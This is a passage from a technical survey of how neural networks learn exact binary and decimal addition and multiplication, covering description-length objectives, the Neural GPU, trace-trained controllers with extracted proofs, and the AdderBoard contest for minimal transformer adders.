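| Fit with L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| Fit with L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | Infinite |
| MDL | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

A test loss is infinite if the network gives zero probability to a symbol that then occurs. Since only the objective changed, this is good evidence that the objective matters. The MDL network fit the training data worst of the four but had the only perfect test score. Minimising network size alone did not work either, because it produced a network with no connections.

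Abudy and others ran the more direct test in 2025, starting from perfect networks. They compared MDL with L1, L2 and no penalty on six formal languages, using both genetic search and gradient descent. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalties on the size of the weights pushed those networks away from their perfect starting points, while MDL did not. One of the six tasks is called arithmetic, but it concerns the syntax of nested sums. The network predicts the next symbol in an expression and never has to work out the expression's value.

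A search can fail even when its objective is good. For strings with two kinds of brackets, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* includes a golden network with a description length of 147,804 bits. MDL correctly ranks this network above the best one that the genetic search found, which needed 148,497 bits and made mistakes.

### Addition leaves no probabilities to estimate

In all of these languages, at least part of the target is a probability that the network has to estimate from a sample. But addition is deterministic. The inputs determine each digit of the answer, so a finite sample can't misrepresent it. A golden adder makes no errors on the training data, so no other network can have a lower classification error there.

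No finite weights minimize the cross-entropy loss. If a network gets every training digit right, doubling its output weights makes it more confident in each digit and lowers the loss. Training that starts from a golden adder will therefore keep changing the weights, although the answers may stay correct.

Anselmi argues that this constant push is harmful because, in a recurrent adder, it keeps the memory changing and makes the weights so large that small rounding errors can corrupt the carry. Anselmi's loss is therefore zero over a whole region, where an exact adder can stop changing.

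Three points complicate the argument. The push weakens as confidence grows, because the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the score is 1 − p, or 0.05 at 95% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. Saturation can also protect a carry from drifting. Finally, Anselmi's loss is a poor measure of correctness. It penalizes overconfidence so heavily that an adder 99% sure of every correct bit has a loss of 4.6 per bit, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. Rescaling the adder's output weights would fix this by bringing it into the flat region.

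Deterministic targets do not always cause trouble. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026), plain recurrent networks scored 100% on both parity and modular arithmetic, while three kinds of transformer scored about 50% on parity, no better than chance.

The larger difficulty is that many networks fit the same training examples perfectly, including some that fail on longer inputs. Shaw and colleagues show this for parity, which is also deterministic. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits and tested it on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The table compares it with one that started from hand-set weights, which a compiler produced from a short program.

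| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training data | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-set | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary loss is lower for the exact weights, but only by 25 bits over 100,000 examples, so it does little to move training away from the wrong solution. The description lengths of the two networks differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

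Shaw and colleagues also made their description length smooth enough for gradient descent. Each weight becomes a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the description is short if many weights cluster tightly around a few shared values. Training from random weights still ended far from the 870 bits. In a smaller experiment, where the network only had to copy four bits, the hand-set weights needed 99 bits in total and the best trained network needed 337. The trained weights had spread out around one broad cluster, while the hand-set ones formed several narrow clusters. For these tasks, the exact weights score better on the objective than the trained ones, but training fails to find them.

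*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* used genetic search to find exact weights for binary addition. The networks trained on 100 sums in one run and 400 in another, and both runs produced networks that were right on all 62,500 test sums. The best conventional recurrent network reached 74.9% with the smaller training set and 79.4% with the larger. The genetic search's network from the larger set is a ripple adder. It computes the carry as half the total, rounded down, and the digit as the total minus twice the carry. A proof shows that it is correct for numbers of any length. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of minimum description length, because the genetic search could also choose a rounding function and adjust the size of the network, while gradient descent could do neither.

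The objection to L1 and L2 also applies to addition, because these penalties act on the weights whatever the targets are. They would penalize the one-layer adder especially heavily, since its largest weight doubles with every extra bit. Addition also has the problem of rare cases, because long carry chains contribute as little to the average loss as long strings of a's do. It does not have the mismatch between sample frequencies and true probabilities.

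MDL can help with addition by choosing among networks that all fit the data, but only if the wrong ones take longer to describe. The two comparison rules of György and colleagues, "greater than or equal to" and "greater than", can use the same threshold neuron with a bias of 1/2 or −1/2. Either bias takes 9 bits to describe, so MDL cannot distinguish the rules until the data include a pair of equal numbers. MDL can even favour the wrong function if no sum in the training set involves a carry, because a network that ignores carries then fits every example and has a shorter description than a real adder.

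## Training procedures that generalise to much longer numbers

Short sums alone do not determine how a network should handle longer ones, so one remedy is to train it on data that show more of the algorithm. Training data can range from questions and answers alone, such as 101 + 110 = 1011, to a record of every action taken by a program that already adds correctly.

### Questions and answers only

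The best-known network to learn long arithmetic from questions and answers is the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It places the problem in the first column of a grid that is four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. It updates all the cells together, each from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere. The number of updates also equals the length of the input, so longer numbers get more space and more time for carries to travel.

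Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on about 200,000 problems with numbers of up to 20 bits. The best networks made no mistakes when tested on adding and multiplying 2,000-bit numbers. An LSTM with attention got 73% of 25-bit sums right and none of the 100-bit ones, and it failed to learn multiplication even on its training data.

These results came from the best of 729 runs with different settings and seeds. Many runs produced networks that worked for 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few worked for 2,000. For multiplication, the network started with six sets of weights, which it used in turn at successive updates. A growing penalty pulled the sets together until one could replace them all. Without this method, most networks failed to fit the training data.

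The original Neural GPU did not learn long decimal multiplication. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever succeeded by training larger networks in base 2, then base 4 and finally base 10. Freivalds and Liepins instead wrote each decimal digit in binary.

Price and colleagues also found that networks with over 99% accuracy on long random sums failed on long carries. Binary adders typically failed when a carry ran past about 20 positions, and decimal adders when it ran past about six. Random sums hardly ever contain longer carries, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because adding sums with long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. After this training, which used 20-digit numbers, the networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30.

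Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random seeds and measured the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%. The best network reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, they would have needed 200 million runs to find a network that could handle a carry of 1,000 digits.

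Networks trained to multiply failed on some problems that look trivial. One network computed 2 × 2 correctly but got it wrong when 99 zeros preceded each 2. With this padding, one network failed on 38 of the 100 products of two single digits. Different networks failed on different padded products, so averaging several networks could remove these errors. Averaging could not fix the errors on long carries, because all the networks made them.

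### Transformers beyond their training length

Standard transformers generalise much worse. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on sums of 10 to 40 digits got none right at 100 digits.

Transformers generalise better to longer numbers when designers help them line up the digits. Position coupling gives digits with the same place value the same position code, and index hints put matching labels next to those digits. Many designs also write the ones digit first, so that the model works out each carry before it needs it. Others use a scratchpad, where the model writes down intermediate steps. These aids give the model part of the algorithm, so it no longer learns from questions and answers alone.

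Papazov and colleagues say such transformers generalise to lengths 2 to 7 times the training length. They cite Zhou and others (2024) and Cho and others (2024) for addition, and Hou and others (2025) and a second 2024 paper by Cho and others for multiplication.

| Source | Task | Training numbers | Test numbers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and others | Addition | Up to 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% |
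| Cho and others | Addition | – | 6–7 times longer | Over 95% |
| Cho and others, second paper | Multiplication | Up to 10 × 10 digits | Up to 20 × 15 digits | At least 78.55% (median) |
| Hou and others | Multiplication | 50 × 3 digits | 100 × 3 digits | 97% |

None of these models is exact at the longer lengths.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided special position codes by training a model on its own answers. They first trained a transformer on two million sums of up to 16 digits, written with the ones digit first. The model then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on those answers, and moved on to the next length. It eventually reached almost perfect accuracy at 100 digits without being given correct answers for sums longer than 16 digits. The method only works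 while nearly all the model's answers are correct. In multiplication, errors accumulated from round to round unless Lee and colleagues filtered the answers, for example by majority vote. A mistake on rare long carries could also survive every round.

More recent work has not eliminated the problem. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes adding longer binary numbers as difficult for ordinary transformers without index hints. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), accuracy on addition falls once the numbers exceed the training range of 1 to 8 digits, even though the test supplies the correct earlier digits of each answer.

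*Rational Transductors* reports a better result for a transformer with an added component that can act as a finite automaton. The paper claims that this model learned the exact rule for carries. Its tests, which went up to 1,000 digits, support this claim but do not prove it. GPT-6.1 Sol and other current models score highly on sums of hundreds of digits, but their training data may contain sums of that length, so these scores don't show how far transformers generalise.

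### What questions and answers can teach in principle

Papazov and colleagues justify their use of recorded actions partly with a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold. Gold considered a learner that sees the value of an unknown function on one input after another and proposes a program after each value. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that computes the function. Gold proved that no learning algorithm can do this for every computable function.

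A short proof assumes that such a learner exists and constructs a function it cannot learn. Suppose the learner has seen a finite list of values, each 0 or 1. The remaining values could be all 0 or all 1. These two continuations give different computable functions, so the learner would have to settle on a different program for each, and at least one of them must make it change its current guess. A second program can try both continuations until the guess changes, keep the values that changed it, and repeat the process. This program computes a function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never settles.

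The theorem rules out a universal learner, but it does not make addition hard to learn. A program that always answers "addition" learns addition without any data. A less trivial learner could go through all programs that obey a fixed time limit and choose the first one that fits the data so far. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) shows that restricting computational complexity removes Gold's obstacle, and addition needs very little computation. The genetic search for short descriptions, for example, found a provably exact binary adder from 400 sums. Papazov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the theorem does not prohibit learning a particular arithmetic algorithm. The Neural GPU's failures on long carries must therefore come from its design or training rather than from a general limit on learning from answers.

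### Training examples for single steps

Back de Luca and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn binary addition and multiplication exactly, but they build the training examples from a known algorithm. Each example teaches one rule for one position. Addition needs four rules per position:

- If the digits are 0 and 1, keep a 1.
- If the digits are 1 and 0, keep a 1.
- If both digits are 1, produce a carry.
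- If a carry is waiting, move it to the next position.

Two zeros need no rule because nothing happens. The trained network runs in a loop and applies the rules at all positions at once, much like the adder that repeats XOR and AND. For 10 + 11 (2 + 3 in decimal), the right position keeps a 1 and the left position produces a carry, which gives 101 (5) in a single pass. Numbers with ℓ bits take at most 2ℓ passes.

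For 10-bit numbers, the training set has 40 examples, while there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible pairs of numbers. In general, the training set has 4ℓ examples for the 4^ℓ pairs of ℓ-bit numbers, so its size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs.

The network receives the digits in encoded form. In the simplest version of the encoding, the input vector has a separate entry for each rule, and each training example has a 1 in a single entry. For an actual sum, the entries for all the rules that apply are nonzero, scaled so that the whole vector has length 1.

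The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, in the limit where that layer becomes infinitely wide. Training changes each weight in a very wide network only slightly, and in the limit the average prediction of networks trained from different seeds is exactly a weighted sum of the training answers. With this encoding, the rules that apply all have the same positive weight in this sum, and the other rules share a weight that is zero or negative.

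An output bit that should be 1 gets a positive contribution from the rule that sets it. Rules that would set the same bit but do not apply can reduce the total. Addition has at most one such rule per bit, and the total would remain positive with up to three. A bit that should be 0 gets no positive contribution. The sign of the average prediction therefore gives the correct bit.

A single network deviates from this average because its starting weights are random. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average N networks and round the result. For one step, every output bit is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

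N ≥ 8 · max(σ²/μ²) · ln(2k′/δ),

where μ is the average prediction for a bit, σ² is its variance between networks, and k′ is the number of training examples. To cover every sum and every step, the required number of networks grows with the square of ℓ.

This is a proof about gradient descent, but it is far from a practical way to train an adder. It gives no finite width that guarantees exactness. Back de Luca and colleagues trained actual networks only on rearranging bits, using 50,000 hidden neurons in each. For addition and multiplication, they evaluated the formula for the infinite-width limit. Longer numbers also need a larger input and new training, so the result is exactness at a fixed length, not length generalisation.

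The encoding also makes the weights easy to set by hand. A single layer without hidden neurons would be exact if its weights were the 40 training answers and it output 1 for every positive total. The network doesn't choose the rules or detect which ones apply, though these steps are much of the work of adding.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) also trains a network on single steps, but its network handles longer numbers without new training. The input is a grid containing the product of each bit of one number with each bit of the other. At each step, these products move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up and pass carries to the next row. A network with 321 parameters learned this update from intermediate states of problems with 2 to 6 bits. It rounds every cell to a whole number after each step.

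Wei's network got every sampled product right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the training length. Five alternatives, including transformers and Mamba, also learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids. Wei concludes that long-range dependency is a "mirage" created by how the problem is laid out. The comparison is good evidence that layout and architecture matter. But Wei chose a layout in which multiplication needs only local steps, and generated the training answers with the correct rule, a rule that a programmer could also have written directly into the network.

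Wei tested only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Getting all 50 right is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A stronger test seems possible, because in a correct run no cell holds a value above 3 and each update depends only on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Checking a few thousand neighbourhoods, including those at the edges, could settle whether the network is exact for every length.

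### Recorded actions

Papazov and colleagues give the learner less detailed instruction, in the form of traces of an expert program. The expert is a small program that moves around an unlimited grid of cells, like a person calculating on squared paper. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. A trace records these symbols and moves but not the expert's internal state, such as "carrying a 1 to the left". The recursive program traces of some earlier work were more informative because they also recorded when one subprogram called another.

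The binary addition expert has 11 states. It takes the last digit of the right-hand number, erases it, carries it over to the left-hand number and adds it there, then returns for the next digit. For 1 + 1, this takes 26 steps. The expert reads the left-hand 1 on four of them:

| Step | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Down |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Right |
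| 13 | 1 | 0 | Left |

The same symbol leads to different actions, so the learner has to work out what the expert must be remembering.

Their controller, the differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST), stores its memory in a list of numbers h. When it reads the symbol x_t, it computes

- h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1} (the new memory)
- B[x_t] h_{t−1} (a score for each symbol it could write)
- C[x_t] h_{t−1} (a score for each move)

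and takes the action with the highest scores. Each symbol has its own tables of weights A, B and C, and there is no activation function. The grid holds the numbers, so the controller's memory does not have to grow with their length.

Anyone who knows the expert's rules can set these weights by hand. The memory then has one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, and every weight is 0 or 1. Training has to find equivalent weights from the traces alone, by predicting the expert's next action. The table gives the results by task. Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each task, which differed in the number of updates and in how the step size changed.

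| Task | Traces | Longest training number | Weights | Longest test number | Runs that passed at this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

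To pass, a controller had to match every action of the expert on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. Papazov and colleagues included the repeated digits because of the Neural GPU's failures. These pairs also test long carries. When both numbers are all 1s in binary, adding the first digit sends a carry through the whole left-hand number. The successful decimal adders got all 50,070,010 steps right when adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s.

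An earlier version, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), reached 3,850 digits in binary addition after training on 20 traces. The test stopped there because the computer ran out of memory. The training data deliberately included short numbers made of one repeated digit. The 2026 version used random numbers apart from the single-digit pairs, so it did not need such examples in training to pass the hardest tests.

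The schedule mattered greatly. All nine binary addition runs passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four of them failed on repeated digits. Performance could also get worse during training. In one run, the controller passed the random tests at 5,000 digits after 200,000 updates, but after 300,000 it passed them only at 1,258 digits. After 400,000 updates, it passed all tests at 5,000 digits. All the runs started from the same weights, so they don't measure variation between seeds. However, Papazov and colleagues report strong length generalisation with three different random data sets.

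An ordinary tanh recurrent network and a GRU (a recurrent network with gates) also passed at the maximum lengths in binary addition and multiplication, so the DFST's unusual design is not essential. A more informative trace does not guarantee a better result. Hou and others trained transformers on traces that included the machine's internal states, but the models only doubled the length of one factor. The external grid and a controller that can track states are probably as important as the traces.

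### Wrong controllers that fit every trace

Even a complete set of short traces does not determine the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues built a binary adder with 14 states that counts the digits of the left-hand number as it scans them and stops at the fourth. Its traces match the expert's on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with up to three digits, counting numbers with different leading zeros separately. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step without solving the problem. They also built a 38-state multiplier that works until the left-hand number has six digits.

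A trained controller could have learned these wrong rules. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues gave a version of the DFST whose weights are probabilities memories of 22 and 33 numbers, enough to represent the wrong adder. Five of six such runs still passed at 5,000 digits, and five of six large multipliers passed at 1,000 digits. Something in the starting weights, the design or gradient descent favoured rules that still work on longer numbers, but nobody has yet identified it.

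A preference for machines with few states does not explain the result. One correct adder that Papazov and colleagues extracted from a trained network has 22 states, while the wrong adder has 14. The memory size also need not match the expert's exactly. Binary adders with memories of 8, 11, 14 and 17 numbers all passed at 5,000 digits, but one with a memory of 5 did not.

The general theoretical guarantees are limited. Papazov and Flammarion prove that traces are enough to identify every computable function in the limit, because the hidden part of the expert is a machine with finitely many states. But the learner in their proof tries machines one after another, which takes exponential time. They also prove that there is no general recipe for a small set of traces that suffices, even for functions computable in linear time.

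### A discrete machine and its proof

Papazov and colleagues turned a trained controller into a table of rules to find out what the controller had learned. They ran the binary adder on 100 sums with numbers of up to ten digits and recorded its memory at every step. They grouped memories that were close together and treated each group as a state. If the same state and symbol led to several states, they merged those states. If merging produced a contradiction, such as two different actions for the same state and symbol, they halved the distance threshold for grouping and started again.

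The version with probabilities allows a more direct method. Papazov and colleagues continued its training with a penalty of

1 − Σp²

for each set of probabilities p, which is zero only if one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. They then took the most likely next state and action in each case. For binary addition, this gave a correct machine with 17 states.

The correctness proofs pair each stage of the expert's calculation with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every pair and every symbol that can occur there, the expert and the machine must write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive at another pair. The 22-state adder requires 50 such checks. A separate argument shows that no other cases can arise. After the expert has processed k digits of the right-hand number, the left-hand number has grown by the value of those digits, and a marker in the row below shows where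 to add the next one. Since this holds for every k, the 50 checks cover numbers of any length.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, which cover all four arithmetic tasks and a controller that simulates arbitrary Turing machines. Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite part. The largest proof, for decimal multiplication, is about a 182-state machine and needs 1,509 checks.

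### Whether the proof covers the neural network

The extracted machines are exact, but the trained networks are exact only if they always behave like those machines. For the first extraction method, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that no further run would change the extracted table. This assumption is better supported for binary addition, where the table stayed the same from the 4th of 100 runs onwards, than for decimal multiplication, where it was still changing shortly before the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.

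For the version with probabilities, the memory is assumed to stay close enough to a single state that the correct action always scores highest. The additional training reduced the unwanted probabilities to about 10⁻⁷, but errors of that size could still overwhelm the correct state within 50 million steps if they simply added up. Longer training reduced these probabilities to the smallest positive values that the 32-bit format can store, which makes failure at any practical length much less likely. Transitions that lead from several states to the same one can also remove errors.

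The DFST's update is linear in its memory, so the drift that Chung and colleagues describe could undermine either assumption. In a 5,000-digit sum, the controller must remember whether it is carrying a 0 or a 1 while it crosses about 5,000 cells, and it must do this 5,000 times. The successful tests show that the errors stayed small enough over that distance, but not that they would over any distance.

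Anyone who only needs a correct adder can run the extracted table and avoid these assumptions. But the expert that produced the training data was already such a table, and it had only 11 states, half as many as the 22-state machine.

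## The same ten-digit adder built by hand and by training

Papazov and colleagues trained networks that work quite differently inside from the program they imitated, so the sizes of the two are hard to compare. In AdderBoard, a public contest that the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started in early 2026, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, either by training it or by working out its weights without training. The board ranks trained and hand-coded entries separately.

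The contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644.

### The rules and the count

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The checking program also tests ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. These cases matter because only about one in five sets of 10,000 random pairs includes a carry that passes through five or more positions.

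The model must use attention and produce its answer one digit at a time. The code that runs it must not do any of the adding. Papailiopoulos's test is whether the same code could perform a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, and many write the ones digit first. A trained entry can use any learning method that is not specific to addition, including evolutionary search.

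The board counts each distinct parameter once. A matrix used in three places counts as one matrix, and a weight repeated across a whole row counts as one number. Position codes made of fixed sines and cosines do not count, following a convention from the original transformer paper, but learned position codes do.

By April 2026, the board listed 21 hand-coded and 19 trained entries. All the hand-coded entries scored 100%, and Papailiopoulos had checked all but one of them. Eight of the trained entries also scored 100%, and the other 11 scored between 99.03% and 99.999%. Several entrants used AI tools to find the weights for their hand-coded entries, so "hand-coded" does not mean that a person did the work.

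### A hand-set adder with five parameters

The smallest published design came from an AI agent in October 2026. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 work on problems whose answers a program can check. One agent designed a five-parameter adder from the task rules in eight minutes, at a cost of $1.05. It chose the weights itself, without training. The adder got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets.

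The input is the ten digits of the first number, a 0, the ten digits of the second number and another 0. Each number starts with its ones digit. The model then writes the answer in the same order, and each digit it writes becomes part of its input.

Attention pairs the digits through a position code that repeats every 11 places, so digit i of the first number, digit i of the second and digit i of the answer all have the same code. When the model is about to write digit i, the last token in its input is digit i − 1 of the answer. One attention head attends to the positions whose code is one step ahead and averages the two input digits there. Multiplying this average by 2 gives their sum.

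The second head looks for the last token's own code, which leads it to the previous pair of digits and the answer digit that the model wrote for them. If s is the sum of that pair and o is the answer digit, this head supplies (s − o)/3. With an incoming carry c and an outgoing carry c′, the rule of addition is

s + c = 10c′ + o,

so s − o equals 10c′ − c. That is 0 or −1 if there is no outgoing carry, and 10 or 9 if there is one. After division by 3, the value is at most 0 or at least 3, and a steep sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5 separates the two cases. At the published gain of 30, its output misses 0 or 1 by no more than about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

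To choose the output, the model gives each digit k from 0 to 9 the score

cos(ω(a + b + carry − k)), with ω = 2π/10.

The cosine is largest when the total and k differ by a multiple of 10, so the model drops the ten without a separate step. For a total of 13, the digit 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.81. The table shows how the model adds 58 and 67.

| Position | Digits | s and o from the previous position | (s − o)/3 | Carry | Total | Output |
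|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 7 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 5, 6 | 15, 5 | 3.33 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0, 0 | 11, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two extra zeros in the input make the first carry 0. They also serve as an eleventh pair of digits, so the last carry becomes the eleventh digit of the sum.

The five parameters are ω, the gain of 2, the carry threshold, the steepness of the carry sigmoid and the sharpness of the attention (60). The attention gives a little weight to the wrong digits. If the score is 60 times the cosine of the angle between two position codes, a digit one place away gets about 0.00007 times the weight of a correct one. This changes the sum by less than 0.01, and it would take an error of 0.5 to change the output digit. The design is a ripple adder that computes each carry from its previous output instead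 of storing it.

### Designs that need double precision

Other entries handle the sum as a single large number. One is the 36-parameter entry that the user alexlitz designed and explains in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. It writes numbers with the largest place first. Its first layer uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. With the right slope, attention to the marker in front of a number falls by a factor of ten at each position, which gives every digit its power of ten.

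The second layer averages the scaled digits over the whole input. The digits already written count as negative, so the result is proportional to the part of the answer that is still missing. The model compares this remainder with each possible next digit and picks the best match.

The remainder needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision, but the 32-bit format has only about seven. The design therefore runs in the 64-bit (double-precision) format, as does a 33-parameter entry on the board. The one-layer adder with doubling weights had the same limitation. Ganesan's adder avoids it because no total exceeds 19.

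### A trained adder with 57 parameters

The smallest trained adder is probably the 57-parameter model in *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), which Claude co-authored. It got all 10,010 test sums right. Like Ganesan's adder, it has one layer and writes the ones digit first. It represents each token with two numbers for the digit and three for the position. Its single attention head computes attention weights from only the position numbers and uses them to combine information from only the digit numbers.

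| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Digit codes | 3 |
| Position codes for the equals sign and the final carry | 6 |
| Attention scores | 13 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| First feedforward layer, with two neurons | 10 |
| Matrix shared by three parts of the network | 10 |
| Normalisation, shared by three parts | 5 |

An ordinary table of digit codes would need 20 numbers. MicroAdder instead places the digits at equal distances along a circle, so that digit d has the code

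(A cos(α + dβ), A sin(α + dβ)),

and training only has to find the radius A, the starting angle α and the step β. It settled on a radius of 11.07 and a step of 7.7°, which puts the ten digits on an arc of about 69°. Ganesan's cosine formula corresponds to a step of 36°, which brings 10 back to the same place as 0. MicroAdder's arc does not close, so the rest of the network has to deal with totals of 10 or more. The two feedforward neurons help detect carries. When Zarechnev tried a version with only one, it got just 60% of the individual output tokens right.

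Much of the saving comes from using the same weights in several places. One 2 × 5 matrix prepares the digits for the attention head, serves as the second feedforward layer, and converts the final result into the form of a digit code. The attention head also uses one matrix to compute both its queries (what a position looks for) and its keys (what other positions offer). This alone would make any two positions score each other equally, so a single trained angle rotates the queries to break the symmetry. Zarechnev took this idea from a hand-coded adder with 40 parameters.

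Zarechnev's account of the carry is inconsistent. In the introduction, Zarechnev argues that a one-layer model cannot pass carries through its earlier outputs and must work them out from the input digits, but later reports that the 57-parameter model does pass them through its outputs. The argument in the introduction is wrong, since Ganesan's one-layer adder passes carries through its outputs.

Zarechnev reached 57 parameters in twelve steps, starting from another entrant's 242-parameter design. After training each version, Zarechnev looked for weights that had become nearly equal or were hardly used, and merged or removed them in the next version. For example, the 74-parameter model learned its own position code, a spiral with a radius of 3.56 that rises by 0.17 per digit. In the next version, Zarechnev fixed these values at 3.5 and 0.15, so they no longer counted as parameters under the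 board's rules. The final training run started from random weights, but earlier runs had helped to choose some of the fixed constants, so how far the network counts as learned depends on the definition.

Some simplifications failed in larger versions of the adder but worked in smaller ones. For example, using one matrix both to prepare the digits and to produce the output ruined the answers at 170 parameters but worked at 74. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that a design is too small or too restricted to be trained.

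### More long carries in the training data

Networks of this size learn addition suddenly. At first, MicroAdder gets many individual digits right but almost no complete sums. After 20,000 to 40,000 training steps, the share of correct sums jumps from near zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In many runs the jump never happened, which Zarechnev attributed to a shortage of long carries in the random training sums.

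The remedy was to make 80% of the early training examples rich in carries and then reduce this share to zero on a fixed schedule. An older schedule used 30% and removed the extra carries once the model got more than 90% of digits right. With a larger share, that rule caused a loop in which accuracy rose, the extra carries disappeared, accuracy fell and the carries came back.

About one seed in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old schedule, while all three seeds succeeded at 74 with the new one. At the old rate, three successes out of three would happen only once in a thousand attempts, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But three runs are too few to rule out a true success rate of only 40%. Zarechnev changed both the share and the schedule, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The project's code page, where Zarechnev uses the name evindor, lists only one working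 seed for each of the 67- and 57-parameter versions.

Earlier work had also added rare carries to the training data. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model for five-digit sums, trained with extra cases such as 44,445 + 55,555 to speed up training. Such data help but do not guarantee success. For *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), researchers trained 46 small models on data with extra edge cases, and 29 of them exceeded 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits.

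The same remedy worked less well for Price and colleagues, because they wanted the Neural GPU to handle carries longer than any in its training data. AdderBoard only tests numbers of up to ten digits, so a training set can include carries of every length that occurs in the test.

### The records and the ratio between them

The table gives the main records. Dashes mark dates for which there is no new figure.

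| Date | Smallest hand-coded | Smallest trained |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2026 | – | 6,080, then 1,644 |
| March 2026 | – | 57 (MicroAdder) |
| April 2026 board | 10 | 62 |
| October 2026 | 5 | – |

The April board lists Zarechnev's 67-parameter version but not the 57-parameter one, so a 62-parameter model by a user called tbukic leads the board's trained category. No trained adder smaller than MicroAdder seems to have appeared since. The 62-parameter model also puts its digits on a circular arc and shares its matrices. tbukic trained it without weight decay, whereas Zarechnev used a small constant amount for the 57-parameter model. Weight decay therefore does not prevent training from succeeding here, although the 74-parameter version needed less of it once grokking began.

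Zarechnev compared the trained adder, which has 57 parameters, with three hand-coded adders that have 36 to 40. The trained adder was 1.43 times the size of the 40-parameter one, and Zarechnev attributed the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. The smallest hand-coded adder on record has since shrunk to 5 parameters, so the same trained model is now 11.4 times as large.

The number of parameters in a single hand-coded design also depends on how they are counted. The designer of the 36-parameter adder counts 95 if every non-zero matrix entry is included, 36 if copying a value adds nothing to the count, and 28 if some digit codes serve two purposes. With different position codes, and with digit codes left out of the count, about 12 would remain. *TinyAdder*, the published code for the design, includes a nine-parameter version described as pushing the rules.

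| Hand-coded adder | Parameters | MicroAdder's size relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAdder, all non-zero weights | 95 | 0.6 |
| Upper end of Zarechnev's comparison | 40 | 1.4 |
| TinyAdder, as ranked on the board | 36 | 1.6 |
| April 2026 record | 10 | 5.7 |
| TinyAdder, most generous count | 9 | 6.3 |
| Ganesan's adder | 5 | 11.4 |

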